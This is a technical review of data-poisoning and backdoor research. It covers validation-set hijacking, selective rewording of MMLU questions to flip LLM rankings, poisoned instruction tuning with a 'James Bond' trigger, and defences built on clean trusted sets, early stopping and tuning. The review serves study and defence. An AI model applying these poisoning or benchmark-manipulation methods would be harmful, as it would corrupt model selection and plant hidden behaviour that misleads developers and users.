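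An effectiveness score measures how much of the possible harm an attack achieved. If the legitimate winner takes 10 milliseconds, the slowest candidate 30 and the selected one 20, the score is 0.5. The score is negative if the selected network is faster than the legitimate winner. The researchers count any score above zero as a success, so the black-box attack on the full CIFAR-10 grid had a 100% success rate for latency even though the selected network was only 0.1% slower than the legitimate winner.

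Attacks on generalisation succeed almost automatically by this definition. The researchers identified the legitimate winner by its lowest loss on the original validation set, then measured generalisation error on the same set, so any other choice counts as a success. A random pick would succeed 90% of the time in a grid of 10 candidates and 99% in a grid of 180. The attack on generalisation had a 100% success rate in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset, grid type and attacker knowledge, but neither paper compares this with a random pick or with random validation images.

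### The averages and the individual results

The preprint's best-known figure, an average attack success rate of 75.42%, is the unweighted mean of 66 percentages, one for each combination of dataset, grid type, metric and attacker knowledge. The average is 95% for MNIST, 77% for CIFAR-10 and 47% for Speech Commands. Without the attacks on generalisation, the overall average falls to 67% and the Speech Commands average to 21%.

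In the preprint, Pajola and colleagues also report that the attack reduced generalisation by an average of 88.30% and increased average latency by 83.33% and average energy use by as much as 105.85%. These figures come from the full grids under full substitution, for which they also give individual results. Each individual result is the hijack metric of the selected network divided by that of the legitimate winner, so 1 means no change and below 1 means the attack backfired.

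| Hijack metric | Attacker | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation error | White-box | 21.27 | 1.12 | 4.14 |
| Generalisation error | Black-box | 21.27 | 1.18 | 2.32 |
| Latency | White-box | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Latency | Black-box | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Energy | White-box | 1.24 | 1.01 | Simulator incompatible |
| Energy | Black-box | 1.24 | 1.01 | Simulator incompatible |
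| Active neurons | White-box | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Active neurons | Black-box | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

The average increases come mostly from MNIST. The six latency ratios have a mean of 1.83, which gives the 83.33% increase, but without MNIST the mean is 0.84. On the other two datasets, the attack therefore lowered the selected network's latency by about 16% on average. No attack on latency, energy or active neurons raised its metric by more than 3% on CIFAR-10, and on Speech Commands all of these attacks lowered the metrics they were meant to raise.

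The other two averages are easy to misread. The preprint's 88.30% for generalisation is 1 − 1/8.55, where 8.55 is the mean of the generalisation ratios. It describes a rise in loss, not an 88% fall in accuracy. The 105.85% for energy pools the simulator's estimates with the counts of active neurons. The simulator's estimates alone rose by 12.65%.

On MNIST, all the attacks selected the same network, whichever metric the attacker had chosen. That network may have failed to train, which would explain the result. A network that gives each digit a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30 on any image, real or meaningless. Well-trained networks are often confidently wrong about meaningless images, so their losses can be much higher. A validation set made up entirely of meaningless images would then favour the failed network, even if nobody had optimised the images for a hijack metric.

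The numbers fit this explanation. If the selected network had a loss of 2.30, the ratio of 21.27 means the legitimate winner would have had a loss of 0.11, which is ordinary for MNIST. The grid also included ten-layer networks with a learning rate of 0.05, which could easily fail to train and would also be slow. The explanation remains a conjecture because the published results do not identify the selected network.

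The MNIST result conflicts with the claim that the attack is stealthy. Pajola and colleagues write that the attack has a negligible effect on classification performance except when it targets generalisation. But if the latency attack on MNIST selected the same network as the generalisation attack, that network's loss was 21 times that of the legitimate winner, and a developer who checked it on the test set would almost certainly notice.

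Partial substitution gave less clear results. Replacing the whole validation set had no obvious advantage over replacing part of it. This fits the ranking example, where extra crafted samples add nothing once B is ahead. The white-box attacks were stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Scores on Speech Commands were erratic, and the average for active neurons was well below zero. The researchers suspect their generator does not suit sequential data such as sound.

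### What the attacker has to know

The abstract of the ESANN paper describes an attack "without any access to training data, model internals, or system configuration", but the black-box attacker in the experiments can read the training and validation data and knows the candidate architectures. This attacker needs a loss for every candidate to compute H, and gets these losses by training substitute models for the whole grid.

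The substitutes therefore differed from the real candidates mainly because of randomness in training. The preprint cites the similar white-box and black-box success rates as evidence that the attack transfers well between models, but this was an easy test of transfer. An attacker who publishes a dataset would not know which hyperparameter grid each user will search, and neither paper tests what happens when the attacker guesses the grid wrong.

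Pajola and colleagues also suggest that a malicious service provider could tamper with a customer's validation data to make the customer pay for a more expensive model. This makes sense when the customer runs the selection, because a provider that runs the selection itself can return the expensive model or report false scores without altering any data.

### Reworded questions for language models

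MOSHI's images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Orlova and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar reversal with samples that still looked like ordinary exam questions. They used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The attacker could reword the question or the instructions but not the answer options, and could read each model's probabilities for the four answers.

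The attack tries word substitutions one at a time and keeps those that pass automatic checks for preserved meaning. The researchers added a rule that the target model must answer wrongly while the reference models still answer correctly. Unlike MOSHI's H, this rule protects the favoured model's score as well as lowering its rival's.

On the original questions, Qwen2-7B scored 0.74 and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B scored 0.58. After the selective rewording, the larger model scored 0.58 and the smaller one 0.62. Without the extra rule, the same kind of attack left the larger model ahead, 0.69 to 0.51. In the Llama 3.2 family, the 11-billion-parameter model fell just behind the 3-billion one, 0.59 to 0.60, but the 3-billion model stayed ahead of the 1-billion one. Attacks that changed single characters reversed none of these rankings.

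In these tests, the attacker could edit every question and had full access to the models, so the results do not show what an outsider could do by editing a few questions. They do show that a poisoned validation set need not look like noise, although a careful reader could still notice some edits, such as the word "altitude" in an unrelated technical question.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies a different use of malicious benchmark data, in which training on the data gives a developer's model a backdoor.

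### Which defences could be expected to work

Neither MOSHI paper tests a defence. *Moshi Moshi?* suggests that a detector of abnormal inputs, such as MagNet, might catch the crafted samples, but adds that future attacks might produce more realistic ones. Judgements about how well other defences would work rest on reasoning, with some support from research on outliers.

File hashes would reveal tampering after a dataset is published. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack that alters image datasets, recommends comparing a dataset's hashes with those of a redundant copy. This does not help if the publisher poisoned the original.

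MOSHI leaves the training set clean, so the developer can compare the validation set with it. If the split was random, a small classifier trained to tell training photographs from validation photographs should do no better than chance. Accuracy well above chance would be a warning. This test should easily expose MOSHI's images, but it might miss subtly reworded text.

A second, private validation set would be a more direct check. In the road-sign example, the developer could set aside 1,000 of the 6,000 training photographs and rank the candidates on those too. This would expose a network with several times the legitimate winner's loss, as in the MNIST and Speech Commands attacks on generalisation, but it could not reliably rank A and B. If the difference between their losses varies from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 1,000 photographs has a standard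 error of 0.016, almost as large as the gap of 0.02. A reversal that small reduces accuracy only slightly, though, so the main remaining danger is a model that is slow or uses a lot of power.

An explicit limit on latency addresses that danger. The developer times every candidate on the intended hardware, rejects those over the limit and only then compares losses. Poisoned validation data then cannot cause a model slower than the limit to be chosen. For example, a limit of twice the latency of the legitimate MNIST winner would have excluded the network that was 3.8 times as slow. A limit on energy would work the same way, but neither limit would stop an attack on generalisation.

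Pajola and colleagues used a single fixed validation set in their experiments and leave cross-validation for future work. Its effect would depend on which data the developer pools. If 137 crafted photographs go into a pool of 7,500, they make up 1.8% of it, and A's lead shrinks only from 0.020 to about 0.016. The attacker would need 682 to reverse the ranking, but one who had replaced all 1,500 validation photographs would have more than enough. Pooling would also put crafted photographs into the training data. Cross-validation on the 6,000 training photographs alone would avoid both problems, because a MOSHI attacker cannot alter them.

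Checking individual losses would work best against extreme samples. The developer can inspect the photographs on which otherwise good candidates do very badly. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites a 1984 result that ordinary cross-validation fails when the data contain outliers. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) recommends replacing the average validation loss with an estimate that outliers cannot dominate.

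One such estimate is a trimmed loss, which ignores the samples with the highest losses. In *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023), a validation score that ignored the worst 10% correlated strongly with the true error, even though the validation data contained outliers. Trimming 10% would probably keep A as the chosen model when the crafted photographs have losses of 2.50 and 2.30, because nearly all of them would be removed. It would probably fail when the losses are 0.45 and 0.25, because it would remove difficult but honest photographs instead. *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) found that selection on trimmed test data worked about as well as selection on clean test data, but described both as "comparably bad".

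The method in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning* (Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle, 2018) splits the held-out data into blocks, averages the difference between two candidates' losses in each block, and takes the median of those averages. A few extreme samples can spoil only a few blocks, so they barely change the median. The method's mathematical guarantee requires at least three times as many blocks as outliers and at most one block for every eight examples in the dataset, so it covers outliers only up to about 4% of the data. Many mild samples are a problem here too. Each photograph that favours B by 0.20 moves its block's average only slightly, but enough of them would move the median.

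Ranking by accuracy instead of loss would also limit the effect of each sample. A crafted photograph can change a candidate's accuracy on 1,500 photographs by at most 0.07 percentage points, however confident the candidate is in a wrong answer. If 10% of the set is crafted, no candidate's accuracy can change by more than 10 points, so a network that guesses at random could not overtake a good one. An attacker could still reverse a close ranking, and the reworded MMLU questions did so on a test scored by accuracy.

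## How clean a trusted set must be

Learned regularisation works only if the examples used to tune it are clean, and many other defences also depend on a clean trusted set. These sets are often small. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes about ten clean examples per class, while Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30. Researchers usually test such defences with a perfectly clean set, but Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured the effect of a little poison in the set.

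### What defences do with trusted examples

In poison detection, the trusted set shows what normal data look like. The detector of Yang and colleagues first trains a classifier on the suspect data and uses it to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features. It then approximates those features with a weighted average of trusted images in the same class and examines the difference. If the differences for many images in one class point in the same direction, a shared trigger is a likely cause. On each of three datasets, the detector found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones, averaged over the attacks tested.

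A defender who has only a finished model can use trusted examples to test it for a backdoor. One method, MNTD, trains 256 clean and 256 poisoned models on the trusted set, then trains a classifier to tell them apart and applies it to the suspect model. Other methods search for a pattern that, when added to trusted images, makes the model assign them to a single class.

The backdoor removal methods Neural Cleanse and I-BAU add a reconstructed trigger to some of the trusted images and keep the correct labels. They then train the model further on these images so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the target label. Robust training methods instead use the trusted set to guide the original training run. MW-Net, for example, gives each training example a weight and adjusts these weights until the model does well on the trusted set.

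### How little poison breaks them

Zeng and colleagues gave five defences a contaminated trusted set. The poison came from simple backdoor attacks, except for MW-Net, where it was wrong labels.

| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (poison detection) | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50%, guessing |
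| MNTD (model detection) | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50%, guessing |
| Neural Cleanse (removal) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4%, no defence |
| I-BAU (removal) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4%, no defence |
| MW-Net (robust training) | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99%, no defence |

Zeng and colleagues say in their abstract that less than 1% contamination is needed, but only I-BAU's figure is below that. MW-Net was much more robust. With a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, it still did 12 percentage points better than using no defence. The table gives only one level of contamination for each defence, so it does not show at what level performance begins to decline. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse because it adds the trigger to fewer trusted images,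 so a few poisoned images can outweigh them.

An even smaller amount of poison broke a newer removal method. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method alters trusted images to change the model's internal representation of them as much as possible, then trains the model to treat the altered images like the originals. With 20,000 clean images, it cut the success rate of one backdoor attack to 0.82%. Adding one image with the attacker's trigger and label raised the rate to 19.03%, and two raised it to 68.68%. With 20, the rate was 98.80%, nearly the same as with no defence.

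The two images made up only 0.01% of the 20,000-image set but 9% of the attacker's target class, which had just 20 clean images. Measuring purity across the whole set can therefore miss a serious problem in one class. Accuracy on clean images didn't reveal the problem either, as it stayed between 60% and 61% throughout.

### Selecting clean data by program or by eye

A developer whose data all come from the web has to pick the trusted examples from the suspect dataset itself. Picking them at random is risky. If 1% of the data are poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of being entirely clean, and a sample of 1,000 has almost no chance.

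Zeng and colleagues tested five existing automatic selection methods on CIFAR-10 against 12 attacks. Each method ranks images by how unusual they seem and keeps the most ordinary. Of the 60 combinations of method and attack, only one produced an entirely clean selection of 1,000 images, and 25 selected more poison than a random pick would have. One method reconstructs a typical image for each class from a model trained on the poisoned data, then picks the images closest to it. Against Narcissus, an attack whose trigger strongly suggests the target class, this method picked only poisoned images for that class, probably because the reconstructed image contained traces of the trigger.

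The researchers also recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and showed each set with its labels to three inspectors. The inspectors missed 8.33% of the images with only a wrong label, 10.8% of those with both a wrong label and altered pixels, and more than 86% of those with only altered pixels. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

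At these rates, inspection would reduce the poison from 10% to about 1.3% for attacks that change both label and pixels, which is still more than I-BAU tolerated. For attacks that change only the pixels, inspection would reduce the poison only to about 9.5%. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so inspectors might do better with higher-resolution images, but the study does not test this.

### How Meta-Sift picks a clean subset

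Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift on the assumption that poison differs from clean data in some way, whatever the attack. A model trained only on the clean part of a dataset should therefore do badly on the poisoned part. Meta-Sift looks for the split that makes the loss on the held-out part as high as possible:

v∗ = arg max over v of Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(w∗(v), zᵢ)

where w∗(v) = arg min over w of Σ vᵢ L(w, zᵢ)

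L is the loss of a model with weights w on example zᵢ. The score vᵢ is 1 if the example is in the training part and 0 if it is in the held-out part. This is another bilevel problem, with training as the inner step.

The training part must also contain at least half the data, as the earlier ridge example shows. A model trained on the ten clean points at (1, 1) has w = 1 and a squared error of 36 on the poison point at (3, 9). A model trained on the poison point alone has w = 3 and a total squared error of 40 on the ten clean points. Without the size requirement, the method would train on the poison point and hold out the clean data.

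Trying every split is impossible for a large dataset, so Meta-Sift lets the scores take any value between 0 and 1. A small network of 100 units computes each score from the example's loss. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train an image classifier for one pass over the whole dataset, with every score at 1.
2. Take a batch of images and make a trial update of the classifier, counting each image's loss in proportion to its score.
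3. Measure the losses after the trial update and adjust the scoring network to raise the total loss of the held-out part. To save time, use gradients from only some of the classifier's last layers.
4. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new scores. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every batch, going through the data once.
5. Run steps 1 to 4 five times with different random seeds, which gives five pairs of classifier and scoring network.
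6. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image, score it with all five pairs and average the results. Keep the highest-scoring images in each class.

This procedure does not directly enforce the size requirement. Most scores stay high because they all start at 1 and training ends after one pass.

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them in all but one of the reported settings on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 50% of the data poisoned, where 12% to 32% of the selected images were poisoned, depending on the attack, compared with none when 40% of the data were poisoned. The selected images also worked well as a trusted set for I-BAU, which cut a backdoor's success rate to 10.65% with them, compared with 12.58% with known clean images and 96.55% with a random selection.

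Meta-Sift took about 500 seconds to run on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. Three of the older methods first had to train a model, which alone took 5,411 seconds, but the other two took 10 and 210 seconds. Meta-Sift also uses a lot of memory. Across attacks, it can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a trusted set but too little to train a good model.

The tests against attackers who know the method are less convincing than the main results. Zeng and colleagues added noise to poisoned images to make them resemble clean data, and Meta-Sift still selected none of them. But the noise also cut the success rate of one of the three attacks, Narcissus, from 100% to below 10%, so that test shows little about poison that can pass as clean and still do harm. The test with the simplest backdoor is better evidence, because that attack kept a success rate of around 90%.

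*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) provides some independent support for sifting. In that paper, defences that normally need clean data did about as well when given examples separated out of a poisoned dataset.

### Verified poison as well as verified clean data

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer examples but needs more information about each one. On CIFAR-10, an expert verifies 22 training images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. The defence then compares every other training image with these 22.

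For the comparison, Han and colleagues train a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes, so that images of the same class get similar features. They do not adjust it to the 22 images, because a model fitted to so few examples would simply memorise them. A suspect image gets the score

g = Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

where sⱼ is its similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ, which the extractor learns in training, sets how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is 0.5 or more.

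Han and colleagues report a value of τ close to 13. At τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images scores 0.83, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.6, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three clean-label attacks, each meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials. With SAGE, they succeeded in at most 5%. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, so roughly a third to a half of the removed images were clean. EPIC, a defence that drops examples with isolated gradients during training, removed more than 19,000 images against one of the attacks.

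SAGE did worse in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisons, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of four clean-label backdoors fell from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

Han and colleagues also ran Meta-Sift, but they discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked images and trained on the rest. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. The result does not contradict Zeng and colleagues, who designed Meta-Sift to rank clean images at the top, not to find all the poison.

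SAGE needs correct expert verdicts on its 22 images, rather than a large set in which every example is clean. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the expert mistakes a poison for a clean image. Judging by the formula, two such mistakes could disable the defence. If a suspect image is equally similar to two confirmed poisons and two poisons that the expert marked as clean, its score cannot reach 0.5.

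The developer also has to find two poisoned images before using SAGE. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake would have to examine about 200 random images on average to find two. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an investigation has found some poisoned images. It also assumes that the remaining poisoned images resemble the confirmed ones, and an attacker could break this assumption by making the poisoned images more varied. Han and colleagues discuss such attacks but do not test any.

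### Rare examples that look like poison

A good trusted set needs more than purity. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets with small but legitimate groups, such as blond men, who make up 0.9% of the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. Models tend to do badly on such groups. A method called Just Train Twice tries to correct this by training a model, collecting the training examples it gets wrong, and repeating them many times in a second training run.

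Poisoned examples are also hard to learn, so the method repeats them. In a backdoor test on CelebA, it picked out 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned examples. The backdoor then worked on 97.7% of test images, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned examples from being repeated.

Poisoning defences can mistake rare clean examples for poison. In a test on a tenth of the CelebA face dataset, the defence EPIC removed images of blond men at about the same rate as poison. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped EPIC from removing rare examples. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the loss.

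Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also present what they call an impossibility result for poison made by flipping labels in the group that the model finds easiest. Under their assumptions, a poisoned example will probably have a higher loss than a legitimate rare one, so a method that repeats high-loss examples will favour the poison. For this probability to reach 90%, the standard deviation of the model's confidence in the given labels within each group must be at most about 12% of the gap between the two groups' averages. Despite its name, the result doesn't rule out filtering, because under the same assumptions a filter that discarded the highest-loss examples first would tend to remove poison before the rare group.

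Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that including rare groups in the trusted set might help a detector tell them from poison, but they did not test this. Experiments on ordinary classes support the idea. When Han and colleagues picked their clean examples without balancing the classes, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 when the classes were balanced. Their main experiments put the balanced figure higher, at roughly 350 to 500 for the same attacks, but that is still far below the unbalanced figure. Yang and colleagues found that very small reference sets missed normal variation within a class and made detection worse.

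How representative the set must be depends on its use. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 images of the attacker's target class from their trusted set, the attack's success rate stayed low, at 0.03%. Their method needs images only to provoke and correct abnormal behaviour, whereas a detector uses its trusted set to define what is normal.

### Building, checking and dividing the set

The safest trusted examples are those that an attacker had no chance to alter. The road-sign developer could photograph some signs personally or use an archive from before any outside supplier was involved. These photographs need to cover the classes and conditions in the full dataset, which they may not do if they all come from one town or one camera. A random sample of that dataset would be more representative, but it might contain poison and can miss rare groups. If 1.2% of photographs show snow-covered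 signs, 100 random photographs have a 30% chance of including none.

Inspecting a random sample gives an upper limit on contamination. If an inspector who misses nothing finds no poison in n examples, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean examples put it below 1%. From the same sample, an inspector who catches 89% of the poison can only put the share below about 1.1%, and one who catches 14%, as in the study's attacks on pixels alone, can only put it below about 7%. Knowing where the data came from is more useful against those attacks than inspecting the examples.

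Spot checks are also too weak to certify that the trusted set is clean. Suppose a set of 1,000 images contains eight poisoned ones, the number that broke I-BAU. Even a perfect inspection of 100 random images would miss all eight about 43% of the time. The developer would need to check every example, which is a good reason to keep the set small.

One trusted set should not serve both tuning and detection, because an attacker who gained access to it could defeat both. In a MOSHI attack, for instance, the crafted validation images would change which model is selected and also make the detector treat such images as normal. Even without an attacker, settings chosen on a set fit its quirks, so testing a detector on the same set overstates how well it works. Yang and colleagues avoid a similar bias within their detector by leaving each trusted image out of its own reconstruction when they set the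 threshold.

Tuning also needs examples in the proportions the model will meet in use, while detection needs enough examples of every class and rare group. With 600 trusted photographs, the road-sign developer could keep 300 in natural proportions for tuning. The developer could use the other 300 for detection, with equal numbers from each class plus extra signs in snow or at night, and store them where no training job can read or change them.

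## Learning rate, batch size and stopping time under poisoning

A developer with no trusted examples can still choose the learning rate and how long to train. Models often fit ordinary examples sooner than poisoned ones, so a run that is short or uses a low learning rate may end before the poison has much effect. However, some poisons work from the start, and in federated learning a higher learning rate for the honest clients weakens a backdoor.

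### Why models often learn poison late

Suppose a model has one weight for an ordinary feature and another for a trigger. Of 1,000 training examples, 990 contain only the ordinary feature and 10 poisoned ones contain only the trigger. Both weights start at 0, and the best value for each is 1. If the loss is half the average squared error, each training step closes a fraction of a weight's remaining distance to 1. That fraction equals the learning rate times the share of examples that contain that weight's feature.

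With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary weight closes 9.9% of its remaining distance at each step and the trigger weight only 0.1%. After 50 steps, the ordinary weight is 0.995 and the trigger weight is 0.05. After 1,000 steps, the trigger weight reaches 0.63. If the developer lowers the learning rate to 0.01 and still trains for 1,000 steps, the ordinary weight again ends very close to 1, but the trigger weight reaches only 0.10.

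Batch size matters partly because it sets the number of steps in each pass through the data. One pass through 1,000 examples takes 10 steps with batches of 100 and 20 steps with batches of 50, so at the same learning rate the smaller batches move the trigger weight further. Smaller batches also make each step noisier, which can make a network less likely to memorise unusual examples, so the net effect is hard to predict.

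An attacker can remove the delay by making the trigger stronger or more common. If the trigger feature has the value 10 instead of 1, each update to its weight changes the model's output 100 times as much, so the model learns the 10 poisoned examples as fast as the 990 clean ones.

### Stopping early against text backdoors

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* that stopping training early could weaken a backdoor in a language model but also lowered validation accuracy somewhat. Their poisoned examples never contained the trigger phrase, so a developer could not find them by searching for the phrase.

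In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off on a 3-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. The researchers put 100 poisoned examples into a training set of about 5,000. Each was a negative text that mentioned James Bond but was labeled positive. They then tested the model on negative texts about James Bond from 13 tasks it had not trained on.

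After ten epochs, or passes through the training data, the model labelled 92.8% of these texts as positive. After two epochs it labelled 21.4% as positive, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten. Training for ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate cut the share to 29.9% but lowered validation accuracy by 8.0%. Stopping early therefore did better on both measures, though Wan and colleagues tried only a few settings.

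The usual early stopping rule would probably not have protected this model, because the validation score was still rising after two epochs. The developer would have to stop training while the model was still improving, without knowing whether the data was poisoned. The safe period may also be shorter for larger models, since the 11-billion-parameter version needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate on the trigger.

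Stopping time also affects how well a developer can find the poison. Poisoned examples tend to have a high loss until the model has learned them, so Wan and colleagues ranked the training examples by loss and removed those at the top. The table gives the share of the training set they had to remove to catch half of the poison:

| Epochs before measuring the loss | Share of training set removed |
|---|---|
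| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

Before any instruction tuning, clean and poisoned examples both have high losses. After six epochs, the model has fitted the poison so well that ranking examples by loss is slightly worse at finding it than picking at random. When the researchers removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest losses and trained again, the backdoor's success rate fell to 35.2% and validation accuracy dropped by 3.0%.

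### Poisons that take effect early

Early stopping gives the least protection against a poison that the model learns first. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared 25 poisons designed to lower a model's overall accuracy. All of them alter every training image, and most make changes too small for a person to notice. The researchers trained an image classifier on each poisoned version of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and recorded its accuracy on clean test images throughout.

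One of the strongest poisons by the usual measure left the classifier with a final accuracy of 8.15%, below the 10% expected from guessing. But the classifier had reached 57.3% earlier in the run, and a developer who stopped at epoch 8 would have avoided most of the damage. Early stopping would have helped less against a much simpler poison, which overlaid every image in a class with the same faint pattern of four coloured squares. Accuracy never rose above 24.51% during training and ended at 11.45%.

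Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how fast the classifier learned each poison by recording the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5. Classifiers that reached this level sooner had lower peak accuracy. This fits the example with two weights, because a pattern that appears in every image of a class is at least as common as any real feature, and a network can detect blocks of colour easily.

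A developer can recognise the peak only with clean validation images. If the validation set comes from the altered data, it also contains the coloured squares, and validation accuracy would probably keep rising while the classifier became useless on real photographs.

In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found no safe stopping point in a different kind of training. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object from a few photographs by learning a list of numbers that acts as a new word. Artists and photographers can poison their own pictures to prevent this. The researchers used five photographs of each of ten objects and a separate vision model to score how similar the generated images were to the clean photographs.

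| Training steps | Clean photographs | Poison that raises the generator's loss | Poison that misleads its image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

At 1,000 steps the poisoned runs had already failed, although the clean run had learned a good deal. Lowering the learning rate tenfold did not help either. After 1,000 steps at that rate, the first poison scored 0.11, but the clean photographs scored only 0.14 because the model had learned so little. All five photographs were poisoned, so the model had no clean majority to learn first.

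Changing which noise levels the model trains on did help. An image generator trains by predicting the noise added to a picture, and Styborski and colleagues found that these poisons act mainly at low or moderate noise levels. On a larger collection of objects, training only at high noise levels raised the score for the loss-raising poison from 0.10 to 0.25. Also compressing the photographs and ignoring the loss outside the object raised it to 0.45, almost the 0.46 that ordinary training achieved on clean photographs.

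### Backdoor learning curves

A developer would like settings that block a backdoor and keep the model accurate however long training lasts. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, offer an explanation of when such settings exist. They imagine turning up the influence of the poison gradually:

w∗(β) = arg min over w of L(D, w) + β L(P, w) + λΩ(w)

As before, D is the clean training data, P is the poison and λ is the regularisation strength. L is the loss on each set of examples, and Ω is the penalty. β sets the weight of each poisoned example in training, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (the same weight as a clean example). A backdoor learning curve plots loss against β, using test inputs that contain the trigger and treating the attacker's label as correct. The sooner the curve falls as β rises, the more easily the model learns the backdoor. Every point on the curve describes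 a fully trained model, so "learning" here means the response to a rising β.

The two-weight example has an exact solution if L is the sum of squared errors and Ω the sum of squared weights. The ordinary weight is 990/(990 + λ) and the trigger weight is 10β/(10β + λ). With λ = 1, the trigger weight is 0.50 at β = 0.1 and 0.91 at β = 1. With λ = 100, it is only 0.09 at β = 1, while the ordinary weight is still 0.91. This larger penalty removes about a tenth of the ordinary feature's effect and about nine tenths of the backdoor's, because 990 examples support the ordinary weight and only 10 support the trigger weight.

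Cinà and colleagues summarise each curve by its slope at β = 0, which they rescale to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0)

In the example, the loss on one triggered input has an initial slope of −20/λ. That gives θ = 0.97 for λ = 1 and θ = 0.13 for λ = 100. A θ near 0 means the model hardly responds to the poison.

The researchers applied the method to linear and nonlinear classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, and to neural networks on ten classes. They varied the size of the networks and trained them for 10 or 50 epochs, reasoning that longer training produces a more complex model. They conclude that backdoors depend on the complexity of the model, the share of poisoned examples, and the size and visibility of the trigger. They also report a range of settings in which models were accurate on clean data and resisted the backdoor. These settings limited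 the model's complexity, which had to increase considerably for the model to learn the backdoor.

The derivation of the slope assumes that training reaches an optimum, so it describes simple classifiers better than large networks whose training stops partway. Drawing the curve also requires examples of the backdoor, which a developer facing a real attack will not have in advance.

### How Mithridates searches for resistant settings

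In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) plant an artificial backdoor that should be easier to learn than any realistic one, so they don't need to know the attack. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input. They argue that an attacker would gain nothing from such a large trigger, because a patch covering 2% to 10% of an image can already fool an unpoisoned model. If a model cannot learn this easy backdoor from a given number of examples, it should not learn a smaller or subtler one from the same number.

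The easy backdoor gives a measure of resistance. The developer plants it in a growing share of the training data, trains a model at each share and records how often the trigger works. Success stays low at first and then climbs steeply. The resistance point is the share at which the curve changes from speeding up to slowing down. In practice, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the share at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. The method has four stages:

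1. Search for settings that give high validation accuracy, as in ordinary tuning.
2. Measure the resistance point with those settings.
3. Plant the easy backdoor in twice that share of the training data. Search again, this time for settings that give high validation accuracy and a low success rate for the backdoor.
4. Measure the resistance point with the new settings.

The second search produces a range of compromises between accuracy and resistance. A tuner that accepts only one score can maximise

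α × (accuracy) − (1 − α) × (backdoor success)

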